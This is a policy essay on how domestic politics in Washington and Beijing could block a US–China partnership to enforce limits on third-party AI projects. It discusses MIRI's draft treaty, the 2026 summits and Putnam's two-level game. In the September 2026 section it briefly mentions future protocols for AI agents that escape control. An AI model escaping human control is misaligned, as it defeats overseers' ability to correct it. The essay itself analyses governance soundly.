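# Domestic political barriers to a US–China AI enforcement partnership

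## What a joint enforcement partnership would ask of Washington and Beijing

The United States and China, the two leading powers in artificial intelligence (AI), have discussed its dangers on and off since 2023. Camp and Bachman (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, date the first official dialogue to a 2024 meeting in Geneva and call the outcomes modest. The most significant came that November, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to keep AI from controlling nuclear weapons. Such promises cover only what the two countries do themselves. Some researchers want the two governments to also act against dangerous AI projects that other people run. No such partnership exists, and even if both leaders wanted one, each would have to win support for it in a political system where many powerful people see the other country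 as the chief threat.

Joint enforcement means coordinated action by the US and China to stop, limit or punish a third-party AI project, meaning one run by another state, a company or a non-state group outside both governments' own programmes. Examples include a laboratory belonging to another country's army, a start-up renting servers in a neutral country, and a criminal gang with stolen model files. Private companies inside the US or China are a borderline case, since each government can deal with its own firms under its own law and would probably resent the other's involvement.

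### Why outsiders matter

If the US and China agreed to stop building AI systems beyond a certain strength, the agreement would provide safety only until someone else built one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) roughly estimates how long that might take. If the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If both countries paused and left everyone else free to continue, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Both figures are times to reach the present frontier. The paper says it is unclear how long anyone would then need to get from there to something catastrophic.

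The argument's strength depends on how much harm one thinks a single outside project could do. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that expects superintelligence (AI that outdoes humans at all cognitive tasks) to cause human extinction if people build it with present methods. On that view, one project anywhere undoes everyone else's restraint. Someone worried mainly about terrorists needs only a much narrower partnership. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reported that in May 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of a joint protocol to keep the most powerful models from non-state bad actors. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) separates the two aims, and its own plan would stop anyone from creating superintelligence, including superpowers and international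 corporations. The narrower aim is also much easier politically, because terrorists have no lobby in either capital, while a rich company or an ally's national laboratory has supporters.

One reply is that outsiders will never get far without hardware. In an essay on states that refuse to join, MIRI points out that American companies, above all NVIDIA, design most AI chips, Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all of the processors, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. A bloc of the US, China and their close allies could shut everyone else out of new hardware. If so, most enforcement would mean refusing sales, and the frightening options would rarely come up.

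Scher and colleagues' appendices estimate that a cluster of 100 NVIDIA H100 chips, worth about $3 million at 2025 prices, would need about 117 days to complete the largest training run their proposal allows. They say that a site with 100,000 such chips is easy to find and one with 10,000 probably is too, but that finding one with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. The computing needed to reach a given level of ability has also been falling about threefold a year, or 27-fold over three years. MIRI thinks a state short of chips would need many years of research to cancel the bloc's advantage through such efficiency gains. Anyone less sure of that has to take the harder forms of enforcement seriously.

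### The MIRI draft agreement

Scher and colleagues also drafted a treaty, which MIRI published in November 2025. They offer it as an illustration, saying that they are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law. It is still the most useful text for examining the domestic political barriers, because it spells out what the two governments would have to do.

The US and China would lead as the first members of an Executive Council that decides by consensus, so either could block any decision. A technical body under the council would count chips, inspect data centres and propose changes to the limits on training, which are based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The draft bans training that uses more than 10²⁴ operations, slightly fewer than the Chinese company DeepSeek had already used to train its V3 model. For training that uses between 10²² and 10²⁴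 operations, a developer must first get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s must move into a declared and monitored facility. The draft also bans research that would make training much cheaper or more powerful.

Under the draft, a Chinese official would hold a veto over an American company's training run, and an American official would hold one over a training run in Shenzhen, before the two governments policed anyone else. The chip rules would be no easier to accept. Sales between members would carry a presumption of approval, which would make China, the main target of American controls on AI chips since 2022, an approved customer. Exports of chipmaking machines would still need the whole council's consent.

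Against states that stay outside, the draft provides four things:

- Members presume to refuse them AI chips and chipmaking machines. Other advanced chips go to them only with the technical body's authorisation, a rule wide enough to catch most modern phone processors.
- Members may spy on them for signs of forbidden work. The draft encourages members to help each other with this but does not oblige them to.
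- Where there is credible evidence of an attempt at superintelligence, members should try trade sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans and the United Nations Security Council, in no fixed order.
- If those fail, or if time is short, a member may sabotage the project by computer, seize its chips or bomb the site. It must publish its reasons and the conditions on which it will stop.

Under the wording on force, a member may attack alone, and the others promise not to treat the attack as a provocation or retaliate. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) confirms that members need only "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" against outsiders. At a minimum, then, Beijing would have to let the US strike a data centre in a third country without interfering or retaliating, and Washington would have to do the same for a Chinese strike. That is less than a joint operation, but it might not be much easier to defend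 at home, especially if the country attacked is a friend. The council reviews each strike afterwards, but because it decides by consensus, it could hardly condemn an American or Chinese one.

### The possible acts, from cheap to costly

The draft groups together actions that differ greatly in what they demand of a government. The order below roughly reflects their political difficulty, though Washington and Beijing would not rank every item the same.

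1. Sharing warnings. A message that a third-party project looks dangerous needs no new law, hardly any money and no publicity, and gives away only what the rival can guess about how the sender found out. The nearest step so far is a channel for AI incidents, agreed in September 2026 together with the US–China "Super Intelligence" Dialogue (SI Dialogue), as Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reported.
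2. Denying chips and cloud computing. Both governments can already refuse export licences, but lawyers dispute whether American export law reaches a foreigner who merely rents chips over the internet, so that part may need legislation. Exporters must know the rules, which makes them public; companies bear most of the cost in lost sales; and the two sides would have to compare notes on suspect buyers.
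3. Pressing host governments. Diplomats can do this without new law, without much money and in private, but a doubtful host will want proof, and proof that the two present together is proof that the rival has seen.
4. Sanctions. An American president can impose them under existing emergency powers, and they cost the treasury little, but they only work in public, because banks must know whom to refuse. The secrets at stake are again the evidence. For Beijing the publicity is the greater problem, since it has long objected to sanctions that the Security Council has not approved.
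5. Sharing intelligence on targets. This may need no new law or money and can stay hidden for a time, but it consists of handing secrets to the rival: where a site is, what it contains and, by inference, which satellite, intercept or informant revealed it.
6. Covert sabotage. American law requires the president to approve such an operation in writing and to inform Congress's intelligence committees, and the money comes from secret budgets. Publicity would wreck it. Working jointly would show the rival one's tools and one's ways into foreign networks, which it could later defend against or copy.
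7. Military force. This needs money and becomes public at once, and a campaign of any length raises the question of whether Congress must authorise it. Even an ally of convenience needs to know flight paths and timings, if only to avoid shooting by mistake.

Scher and colleagues cite precedents for the last two from Iran and Iraq. The US and Israel reportedly built Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked many Iranian centrifuges in 2010, and both countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. In 1998, after Iraq failed to comply with United Nations weapons inspections, the US and Britain bombed it to set back its ability to make weapons of mass destruction. These cases show that states will use sabotage and bombing to stop a technology they fear. They are poor evidence on whether rivals could do so together, because each time the US acted with a close partner with which it had shared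 intelligence for decades.

The two governments also cannot count on starting with the mildest measures. The draft lets members skip sanctions when time is short, as it would be during a training run that takes days or weeks. Politicians who had accepted a channel for warnings might then have to decide about sabotage without trying sanctions first.

### Who has a say in each capital

In the United States, the president conducts diplomacy, commands the armed forces and directs the agencies that license exports and gather intelligence. The president could therefore begin most of the acts above alone, but Congress can make them hard to continue. The House of Representatives, whose members all face election every two years, and the Senate, whose members serve six-year terms, must pass the same text before a bill goes to the president. Two-thirds of each chamber can override a veto. Two-thirds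 of the Senate must also approve a treaty, which is one reason presidents often prefer agreements they can make alone. Much of Congress's work happens in committees, which draft bills and summon officials to testify. The intelligence committees also hear about secret operations.

Congress's strongest power is its control of spending. Agencies can spend only what it grants, normally in yearly spending laws, and a single clause in one of these laws, called an appropriations rider, can forbid the use of funds for a particular purpose. Congress can also attach other legislation to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defence law, which it almost never fails to pass. Camp and Bachman note that the country's main AI statute, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, became law in this way. An opponent of cooperation with China can therefore block it by adding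 a sentence to a bill that has to pass, without winning a debate about AI.

China has no opposition party, no competitive national election and a legislature that very rarely refuses the leadership anything. Authority runs through the Chinese Communist Party, whose top body is the Politburo Standing Committee. The committee has had seven members, all men, since the Party congress of 2022. Xi leads it and also chairs the commission that commands the armed forces. The Standing Committee's decision would formally settle the matter, but others would have to carry it out. The security organs, chiefly the Ministry of State Security (espionage and counter-espionage), the Ministry of Public Security (policing) and the military, hold the secrets that a partnership would need, and they would have to let American inspectors into places they guard. The propaganda system, run by a department of the Party's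 Central Committee, guides the press and, with the internet regulator, controls what people may read and post. It can keep an awkward arrangement out of the news, which no American president can do, though it could do little to hide the bombing of a building abroad.

Even willing leaders would face a bureaucratic problem. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, expertise in testing AI models and political authority are often in different offices in both countries. In the United States, at least nine bodies, from the National Security Agency to the Treasury, share the work, and none is clearly in charge. A partnership would need someone to decide whether a foreign project was dangerous enough to act against, and it is not obvious who that would be.

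### Blocked, constrained, reversed

Domestic politics can block, constrain or reverse a deal. A deal is blocked if the two governments never make it, either because legislators forbid it or because a leader foresees the political damage and does not try. It is constrained if they make it but opponents render it ineffective. For example, Congress might withhold the inspectors' salaries, or China's security services might share nothing useful through the joint channel. It is reversed if it takes effect and a government later abandons it.

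Scher and colleagues, writing for MIRI, attribute the lack of an agreement today to a lack of political will, which they say would exist if people, including world leaders, understood the risk. That may be right about leaders, but legislators, security services and companies have their own interests. MIRI's essay on holdouts describes one way those interests would lead to resistance. Firms outside the agreement could undercut firms inside it because they wouldn't bear its costs, and the firms that lost business would lobby their governments to stay out.

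A new government could abandon the partnership even if the danger had not changed. Biden signed an order on safe AI in October 2023, and the Trump administration revoked it in January 2025. Because that order involved no foreign partner, its revocation shows how easily a domestic order can be undone, but not how a pact with Beijing would fare. To guard against withdrawal, Scher and colleagues would require a year's notice and make the departing country ship out or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking machines. The other members could insist on this with a small state, but it is hard to see who would do so with the US or China. They mention a remedy, switches that would let each of the two countries permanently shut off the other's chips, but leave it out of their draft. Getting Congress to accept a Chinese switch inside American data centres would be about as hard as anything on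 the list above.

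## What the two leaders agreed on AI in 2026 and what they left out

Even the least demanding of those acts, a warning about somebody else's project, requires officials on both sides to know whom to call. The two governments began to build that contact under Biden but let it lapse. They started again in 2026, when Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The two governments' accounts of these meetings often differ.

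### What remained of the Biden-era talks

Biden and Xi agreed to set up government talks on AI when they met south of San Francisco on 15 November 2023, according to *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023), by China's state news agency, Xinhua. Officials met once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Both sides called the meeting "constructive", a word that commits neither to much, according to Xu and Yang's *Mechanism offers platform for China, US to contribute to global AI regulation* (2024). The White House's National Security Council and the State Department led the American team, while several Chinese ministries and China's internet regulator attended in support. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that Beijing valued the talks mostly as a way to steady the whole relationship, as it had valued climate talks, while Washington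 wanted a specialist channel on safety risks.

The promise on nuclear weapons that Biden and Xi made in Lima in November 2024 was the high point of US–China cooperation on AI. Officials had planned a second round of talks, but it did not take place after Trump returned to office in January 2025, according to Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026). When Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, they named AI as a promising field for cooperation but went no further. In September 2026, Xiao, a security scholar at Tsinghua University, wrote in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without an official dialogue.

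So a channel for AI cooperation has already lapsed once after a change of president, without a vote or a denunciation, because the next meeting never took place. The Fudan researchers give no reason, and it is unclear from the record whether the new administration disliked the talks or had other priorities.

### Beijing, May 2026: a protocol that one side mentioned

A week before Trump's visit of 13–15 May, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had narrowed the possible AI agenda to three risks. The Fudan researchers list them as failures or loss of control of the most advanced models, autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably, and large attacks by terrorists or criminals using open-source models, which anyone can download. Bessent's remark about a protocol against non-state actors, made in a television interview on 14 May, addressed the third risk. This is the closest the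 two countries have come so far to a shared aim concerning third parties.

According to Lawder's report of the interview, the protocol would amount to a set of best practices. Anthropic's new model Mythos had just exposed serious flaws in widely used software, banks were hurrying to repair their systems, and officials feared what criminals might do with such a tool. Such best practices protect models that American and Chinese companies already own, but they would not oblige either government to do anything about a model that somebody else was building.

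Bessent also presented the talks to Americans as a product of American strength. He told the interviewer that it was "of utmost importance" to keep the US lead, that Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails because of that lead, and that he did not think there would be any discussions if China were ahead. He said the US would put its own practices and values into the rules and "then roll those out to the world". That may be a good way to defend talks with China on American television, but it would be awkward for a Chinese official to confirm.

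China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (2026), the transcript of his 15 May question session, covers military contacts, public health, tourism, student exchanges and Taiwan but does not mention AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) does not mention it either, though it lists 200 Boeing aircraft and the reopening of the Chinese market to American beef. The first Chinese confirmation that the leaders had discussed AI came on 19 May, when Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun, answering a reporter's question, said they had held "constructive exchanges" on AI and agreed on a dialogue between the two governments. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) does not mention a protocol or non-state actors. The American public heard of a plan against third parties from one cabinet member,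 while the Chinese public was told only of a dialogue.

The same documents show that the leaders sometimes take positions on other countries' dangerous technology. According to the White House, Trump and Xi agreed that Iran cannot have a nuclear weapon and confirmed a shared goal of denuclearising North Korea. Wang's version was softer. He did not mention North Korea, and on Iran he stressed Xi's view that force cannot solve problems and dialogue is the only right choice. If Beijing took the same line on AI, it would support the early items on the list of enforcement acts but balk at the last two. Its public statement about Iran is only weak evidence of how it would act on AI, because China has interests in Iran that it would not have in a rogue data centre elsewhere.

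Little came of the Beijing talks over the summer. In *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, Stan (2026) wrote on 19 September that the two sides had signed nothing on AI and that the chips Washington had licensed for sale to China were still not reaching the country.

### New York and Washington, September 2026

Neither government went into the autumn talks wanting to slow AI down. The Trump administration had rejected American companies' calls to pace development because of the race with China. Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 16 September that China's Foreign Ministry had also pushed back against those calls and warned against "fear-mongering". Bessent told them that the US was open to discussing "shared risks" and that he expected the talks to cover both closed models and open-weight ones, whose parameters the developer publishes. Covering open-weight models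 matters because third parties with little hardware can still download and adapt them.

Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang in New York on Sunday 20 September. Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. He told reporters he wanted "a shared vision of common goals and common threats", according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). According to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026), Bessent presented the mechanism as a means of communication, not as anything like a treaty. Greer said the talks had excluded export controls on AI chips and chipmaking machines, the subject Beijing most wanted to reopen, the same article reports.

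Chinese readers learned much less. After a paragraph on trade, the Xinhua report published as China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) ends with a single sentence saying that the teams had also held dialogues on AI. It omits the American proposal. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that four days later China's Ministry of Commerce officially described the event as the two countries' first dialogue on AI under their economic and trade consultation mechanism.

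In 2024 the White House's security staff and diplomats led the talks for the US, while in 2026 trade and finance officials led on both sides. The Fudan researchers see this as a practical choice, because the trade teams meet often and their channel is stable. But the officials who would have to share intelligence or plan an operation against a third-party project work in other parts of government, and none of the reports mention them taking part.

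On the day of the summit, 24 September, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to leave it "exactly where it is", and that China took the same position, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). His claim about China is doubtful, because The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi urged safeguards at the White House while Trump resisted curbs. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, pointed out that American officials were discussing guardrails while Trump was rejecting them in public.

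Two days later both governments published lists of results. The wording on AI is so close that the two sides must have negotiated it. The table compares the White House text, as it appears in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), with the Chinese text from Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

| Subject | White House | Chinese list |
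|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "By" November 2026 | "In" November 2026 |
| Incident channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |
| Vocabulary | Leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | No such agreement |
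| Iran | Can never have a nuclear weapon | Should honour its commitment not to develop nuclear weapons |

The dispute over vocabulary is less substantial than it looks, since Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI. He prefers the term because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. Its use in the dialogue's American name does not mean that the two governments have begun to discuss the superhuman systems that worry MIRI.

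The stated purpose is for the governments to "exchange views" on AI. Just above the AI item in the Chinese list, an item on drugs reports that police from the two countries have "jointly cracked multiple cases" and caught dozens of suspects. Beijing is therefore willing to tell its own public that Chinese and American officers pursue private criminals together. This is a modest precedent because the arrests took place inside the two countries, but the drug item is the only passage in either text that resembles enforcement.

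The incident channel drew comparisons with the Cold War hotline. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to disclose. Bessent suggested that later discussions could take up protocols for AI agents that escape control and for the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, although in May he had said that the two sides would set up a protocol. On 28 September, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo welcomed the dialogue as an "important pathway" and in the same answer called for the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, 2026). A two-country partnership that polices everyone else would fit badly with a central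 UN role.

### The chip restrictions and the Shenzhen meeting

In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he hoped the next round of dialogue would guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstanding. He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also warned that their interests "will not always coincide", as quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). His aims for the dialogue concern the two countries' own models. So does the alert channel as Bessent describes it, through which each side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*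 (2026). That description does not cover warnings about a dangerous-looking laboratory in a third country, though officials could still send them.

On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. The new measures also cover chips in data centres outside China where Chinese customers can rent computing power. Bessent said in an interview on 20 November that remote access "has been curtailed", according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, the H200, remained the best that Chinese firms could buy under licence. Washington had cleared around ten Chinese companies to buy it in May, but CFR's *Trump Wraps China Visit* (2026) noted at the time that no deliveries had followed. By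 November Bessent was blaming a lack of Chinese orders, as China tried to build its own chip industry.

These rules directly affect joint enforcement because the two governments would have to share information about suspect customers to deny chips and cloud computing to a third-party project. Under the November rules, those customers are Chinese. In the same interview, Bessent called a US technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

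The leaders talked for about an hour on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Three claims about AI came out of the meeting, and some are better supported than others.

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a report on a financial news site, says that Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. It also has Trump saying that he and Xi discussed superintelligence without going into what it meant. Neither the official Chinese account nor Bessent's description of the results includes the phrase "minimum guardrails", so it should count as unconfirmed.

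The second claim comes from Bessent, who listed among the trip's major achievements an agreement that humans should always be involved when AI takes part in military decisions, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". If Xi did agree, the promise goes well beyond Lima, which covered only nuclear weapons. But "major" is undefined, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, wrote that neither side had explained how the pledge would work. Xinhua's report, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not include the pledge. In it, Xi urges the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, in general terms that include armies without naming them. The report presents this as Xi's proposal and does not indicate that Trump accepted it.

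Third, both men restated their different positions on AI rules. Trump told the APEC leaders that the US opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, though he granted that the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management. Xi had asked for shared rules and technical standards at a conference in Shanghai in July, and in Shenzhen he asked for coordination. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that China's Foreign Ministry also recorded a call from Trump for cooperation on "super intelligence", but the ministry's account describes no specific mechanism. Trump's speech rules out the treaty with limits on training that MIRI drafted, but it does not rule out joint enforcement, because a president can reject global rules and still want a private arrangement with one rival.

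### Whether the SI Dialogue has met

Whether the dialogue has met depends on what counts as a meeting. Both September texts refer to the "next" exchange, which fits the Chinese view that the New York talks were the first. By that count, the dialogue met once before it formally existed, and that meeting produced the incident channel. On 17 November, EconoTimes still described the session due that month as upcoming. By early December, no account had come to light of a session separate from the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, or of its results. The Korea Times thought the White House's phrase probably referred to that meeting. If so, the two governments met their deadline by discussing AI for part of an hour-long conversation.

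Other bodies from the same summits moved faster than the AI channel. In May, Trump and Xi launched the Board of Trade, which is to agree on tariff cuts. It held its first meeting by video on 13 November, China's Commerce Ministry announced (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Neither government has said publicly who will staff the AI channel or what should happen after an alert. Officials may be settling these matters in private, as they might well do with a security hotline. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told Ng that the two sides may prefer to start with easier subjects, such as farm trade, to show results and build trust.

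### Domestic politics, strategy or indifference

The two leaders talked about AI repeatedly and in a friendly tone, but the published accounts include no promise to act together against a project that neither of them runs. Three explanations could explain this omission.

Domestic politics is one barrier. US officials pursue guardrails while the president disowns them in public, as one would expect if looking soft on China were politically damaging at home. Lawmakers had sent letters before the September summit, and chip bills were moving through Congress. American agencies also disagree with each other. Bessent, who leads the AI talks, said in May that he knew nothing of the H200 approvals because the Commerce Department decides them. Reuters reported that in November he played down his own stated differences with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip restrictions. Those differences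 followed a scandal at Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after reports of a relationship with a woman American security services suspect is a Chinese intelligence asset. Beijing calls the accusations groundless, and Nvidia said its board had no reason to believe that anyone had compromised company secrets. The Fudan researchers expect a hard-line consensus and disputes between agencies in the US to limit what the dialogue produces. They do not discuss what might limit it on the Chinese side.

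Strategic interests can explain the same facts even without domestic opposition. A government that believes it is ahead has reason to avoid rules that would help the other catch up, and Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks safety talks are useful for relations but wants tighter export controls alongside them, which is roughly what Washington did in November. Beijing also has reasons to hold back. It wants the talks to cover chip controls, favours the United Nations, and is wary of a G2 in which two powers run the world.

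Or perhaps neither leader cares much about dangerous AI projects elsewhere. Trump's wish to leave AI where it is would fit this explanation, as would the Chinese habit of giving AI one line in a report on tariffs.

Evidence that domestic opposition blocked a deal would be a leader committing to something and then retreating when opponents objected. The May protocol is the only candidate. Bessent announced it, but no official list of results has included it, and by September it was only a topic for a later meeting. There is no record of a congressional committee or a Chinese security agency objecting to it, and Beijing never confirmed that it had agreed to it. China publishes so little about its internal disputes that the lack of a recorded objection there is almost no evidence that none occurred.

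The AI talks are fragile because they depend heavily on Trump and Xi personally. Ng reported that in Shenzhen, Trump told Xi there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Trump's party had just lost control of Congress in the midterm elections. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and the two men were due to discuss its future in Miami in mid-December. Because trade officials also run the AI talks, a breakdown in tariff negotiations could end them even if neither government objected to cooperating on AI.

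## Theory: how domestic politics can defeat a deal that leaders want

Trump and Xi could both want to act against dangerous third-party projects and still fail to agree, or agree and then be unable to keep their word. Political scientists have several theories of how this happens, but they developed them to explain trade talks, arms control and military crises, so the theories fit joint enforcement imperfectly.

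### The two-level game

The standard account, Putnam's *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988), starts from the Bonn economic summit of 1978, where Germany promised a fiscal stimulus worth 1 percent of its national product and President Jimmy Carter promised to lift controls on American oil prices by the end of 1980. Both promises had strong opponents at home. Putnam found that a powerful minority inside each government already wanted what the other governments were demanding. Neither the minority nor the foreign pressure would have succeeded alone. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt privately favoured the stimulus but acted reluctant to the end.

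Putnam described such bargaining as a two-level game. The leaders negotiate with each other at Level I, then each takes the result home for ratification at Level II. Putnam defines ratification as any domestic decision needed to endorse the agreement or carry it out, so it includes a trade union's willingness to go along as well as a Senate vote. Ratification does not require democracy, and Putnam gives the example of Japan in 1930, where the armed forces had a special role in approving a naval treaty. On this definition, China's Ministry of State Security takes part in ratification whenever it decides how much to contribute to a joint channel.

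A country's win-set is the set of agreements that would gain approval at home in a yes-or-no decision. Both countries must accept the same text, since any change made at home reopens the negotiation. A deal is therefore possible only if the two win-sets overlap. Before the Falklands War, Britain and Argentina reached several tentative agreements, but one capital or the other rejected each one for domestic reasons.

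Leaders who expect a deal to be rejected at home may never propose it. Putnam also mentions the American and Iranian plan to trade arms for hostages in the 1980s. Both governments seem to have favoured it, but it collapsed as soon as the public learned of it.

### A worked example

Enforcement can be placed on a scale from 0, where the US and China do nothing about third-party projects, to 100, where they jointly bomb them. Sharing warnings might be at 10, denying chips at 25, sanctions at 50 and sabotage at 80. These numbers are invented.

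| | The leader would accept | Domestic politics would accept |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 30–80 | 50–75 |
| China | 20–60 | 5–35 |
| Overlap | 30–60 | None |

Without domestic constraints, the two leaders might settle at 45, a mixture of chip denial and joint pressure on host governments. Under the table's assumptions, Congress would tolerate a distrusted partner only in return for a strong deal, so it rejects 45 as too weak. Chinese ministries and security organs, which dislike sanctions outside the United Nations, reject it as too harsh. No point on the scale is acceptable in both countries, and points between 35 and 50 are acceptable in neither.

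The American range could easily be wrong. Congress might prefer the weakest deal available and accept anything from 0 to 30. The win-sets would then overlap from 5 to 30, and the obstacle would be the president, who wants at least 30. Putnam allows for this by giving the leader a veto too. In 1919 perhaps 80 percent of the American public and of the Senate would have accepted the Versailles Treaty with reservations that Britain and France could tolerate. President Woodrow Wilson refused, telling the French ambassador, "I shall consent to nothing." Historians can easily mistake this kind of failure for obstruction by the legislature.

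A single scale also leaves out trade-offs between issues. In 1978 a majority of Americans might have opposed higher oil prices, but some of them would have accepted the increase in exchange for export jobs that only a foreign government's stimulus could provide. Putnam calls this synergistic linkage. It adds an option that domestic politics could not supply alone, without changing anyone's opinion of oil prices. An American president might likewise win votes for an AI deal by securing Chinese farm purchases, and Xi might win over doubters by securing access to chips. This is a reason to leave trade officials in charge of the AI talks, even though a tariff dispute could then end them.

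### What widens and narrows a win-set

The people who ratify a deal compare it with no deal, so the win-set shrinks when they think failure would do them little harm. Putnam expected this to make self-sufficient countries such as the US reluctant partners. For joint enforcement, how harmful failure seems depends on what people believe about AI. A legislator who shares MIRI's fear of extinction would accept almost any effective partnership, while a legislator who thinks foreign projects are years behind has little reason to accept an embarrassing one.

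The kind of domestic disagreement also matters. When groups at home want the same thing and differ only on how hard to push for it, hawks threaten the deal and division makes it less likely. If groups want different things, some may find silent allies in the other country. For example, American chip sellers and Chinese AI companies would both welcome a pact that reopened trade in chips. But they would be supporting the trade part of the deal, and their support might weaken if enforcement meant turning away other customers.

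Requiring a two-thirds vote for ratification shrinks the win-set, the range of deals that could be ratified at home, while strong party discipline enlarges it. Publicity tends to bring in groups that worry less about talks failing, which is why professional diplomats like secrecy. Leaders can also buy support, as Carter did by offering public works projects to wavering senators to get the Panama Canal treaty ratified.

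A small win-set does strengthen a negotiator's bargaining position. Suppose, contrary to the table, that Congress would accept 30–75 and Chinese politics would allow 5–45, so that any deal between 30 and 45 would pass. If Congress now rules out anything below 40, the president can truthfully tell Beijing that only 40–45 remains, and Beijing must accept a deal in that range or get none. If Congress raises its minimum to 50, no deal can pass. During the Panama negotiations, the US Secretary of State repeatedly reminded the Panamanians that the treaty had to satisfy at least 67 senators. Chinese negotiators can use this tactic less convincingly, because foreigners will doubt that domestic critics can stop an entrenched dictatorship from making a deal.

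Beijing may even have reason to help a president who has hawkish critics. Clare (2013), in *Hawks, Doves, and International Cooperation*, argues that a dove facing a hawkish opposition gets more concessions, because a foreign rival would rather keep the dove in office than deal with a hawkish successor. That gives an American president some leverage, if Xi can get the concessions through his own system.

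### Breaking a promise without meaning to

Most theories of cooperation focus on cheating, which Putnam calls voluntary defection, where a government breaks a promise because it gains by doing so. Involuntary defection happens when a leader wants to keep a promise but cannot win enough support at home to do so. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks in the 1960s, American negotiators agreed to abolish a customs rule called the American Selling Price, but Congress never ratified the change. Prime Minister Eisaku Satō of Japan similarly failed to keep a promise on textiles he had made to President Richard Nixon.

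Foreign governments find it hard to tell whether a partner broke a deal by choice or because its legislature blocked it, and a government that cheats has reason to blame its legislature. If Washington promised to license chips for Chinese companies that accepted inspection, and Congress then forbade the sales, Beijing would lose the same access to chips as if the president had lied. A partner that doubts the other's ability to deliver will demand more concessions before it signs, and may exaggerate its doubts to get them.

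A deal can also lose domestic support after years of working properly. Suppose a government gains B if its partner keeps the deal and loses L if it joins and the partner later leaves, both measured against staying out. L would include secrets already handed over and enemies made by earlier enforcement. If p is the chance that the partner stays, joining is worth

pB − (1 − p)L

and this is positive only when p is greater than L/(B + L). With B = 10 and L = 15, p must exceed 15/25, or 0.6.

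Now suppose that Beijing is deciding, and that each of the next three American presidential elections carries a 20 percent risk of bringing in an administration that leaves the deal. The chance that the deal survives all three is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. Joining is worth 5.1 − 7.3, a loss of 2.2, so Beijing refuses even though both leaders favour the deal and neither intends to cheat. These numbers are also invented, and fairly small changes to them reverse the answer.

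| Change to the example | Chance of survival | Chance needed | Beijing's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 0.60 | Refuse |
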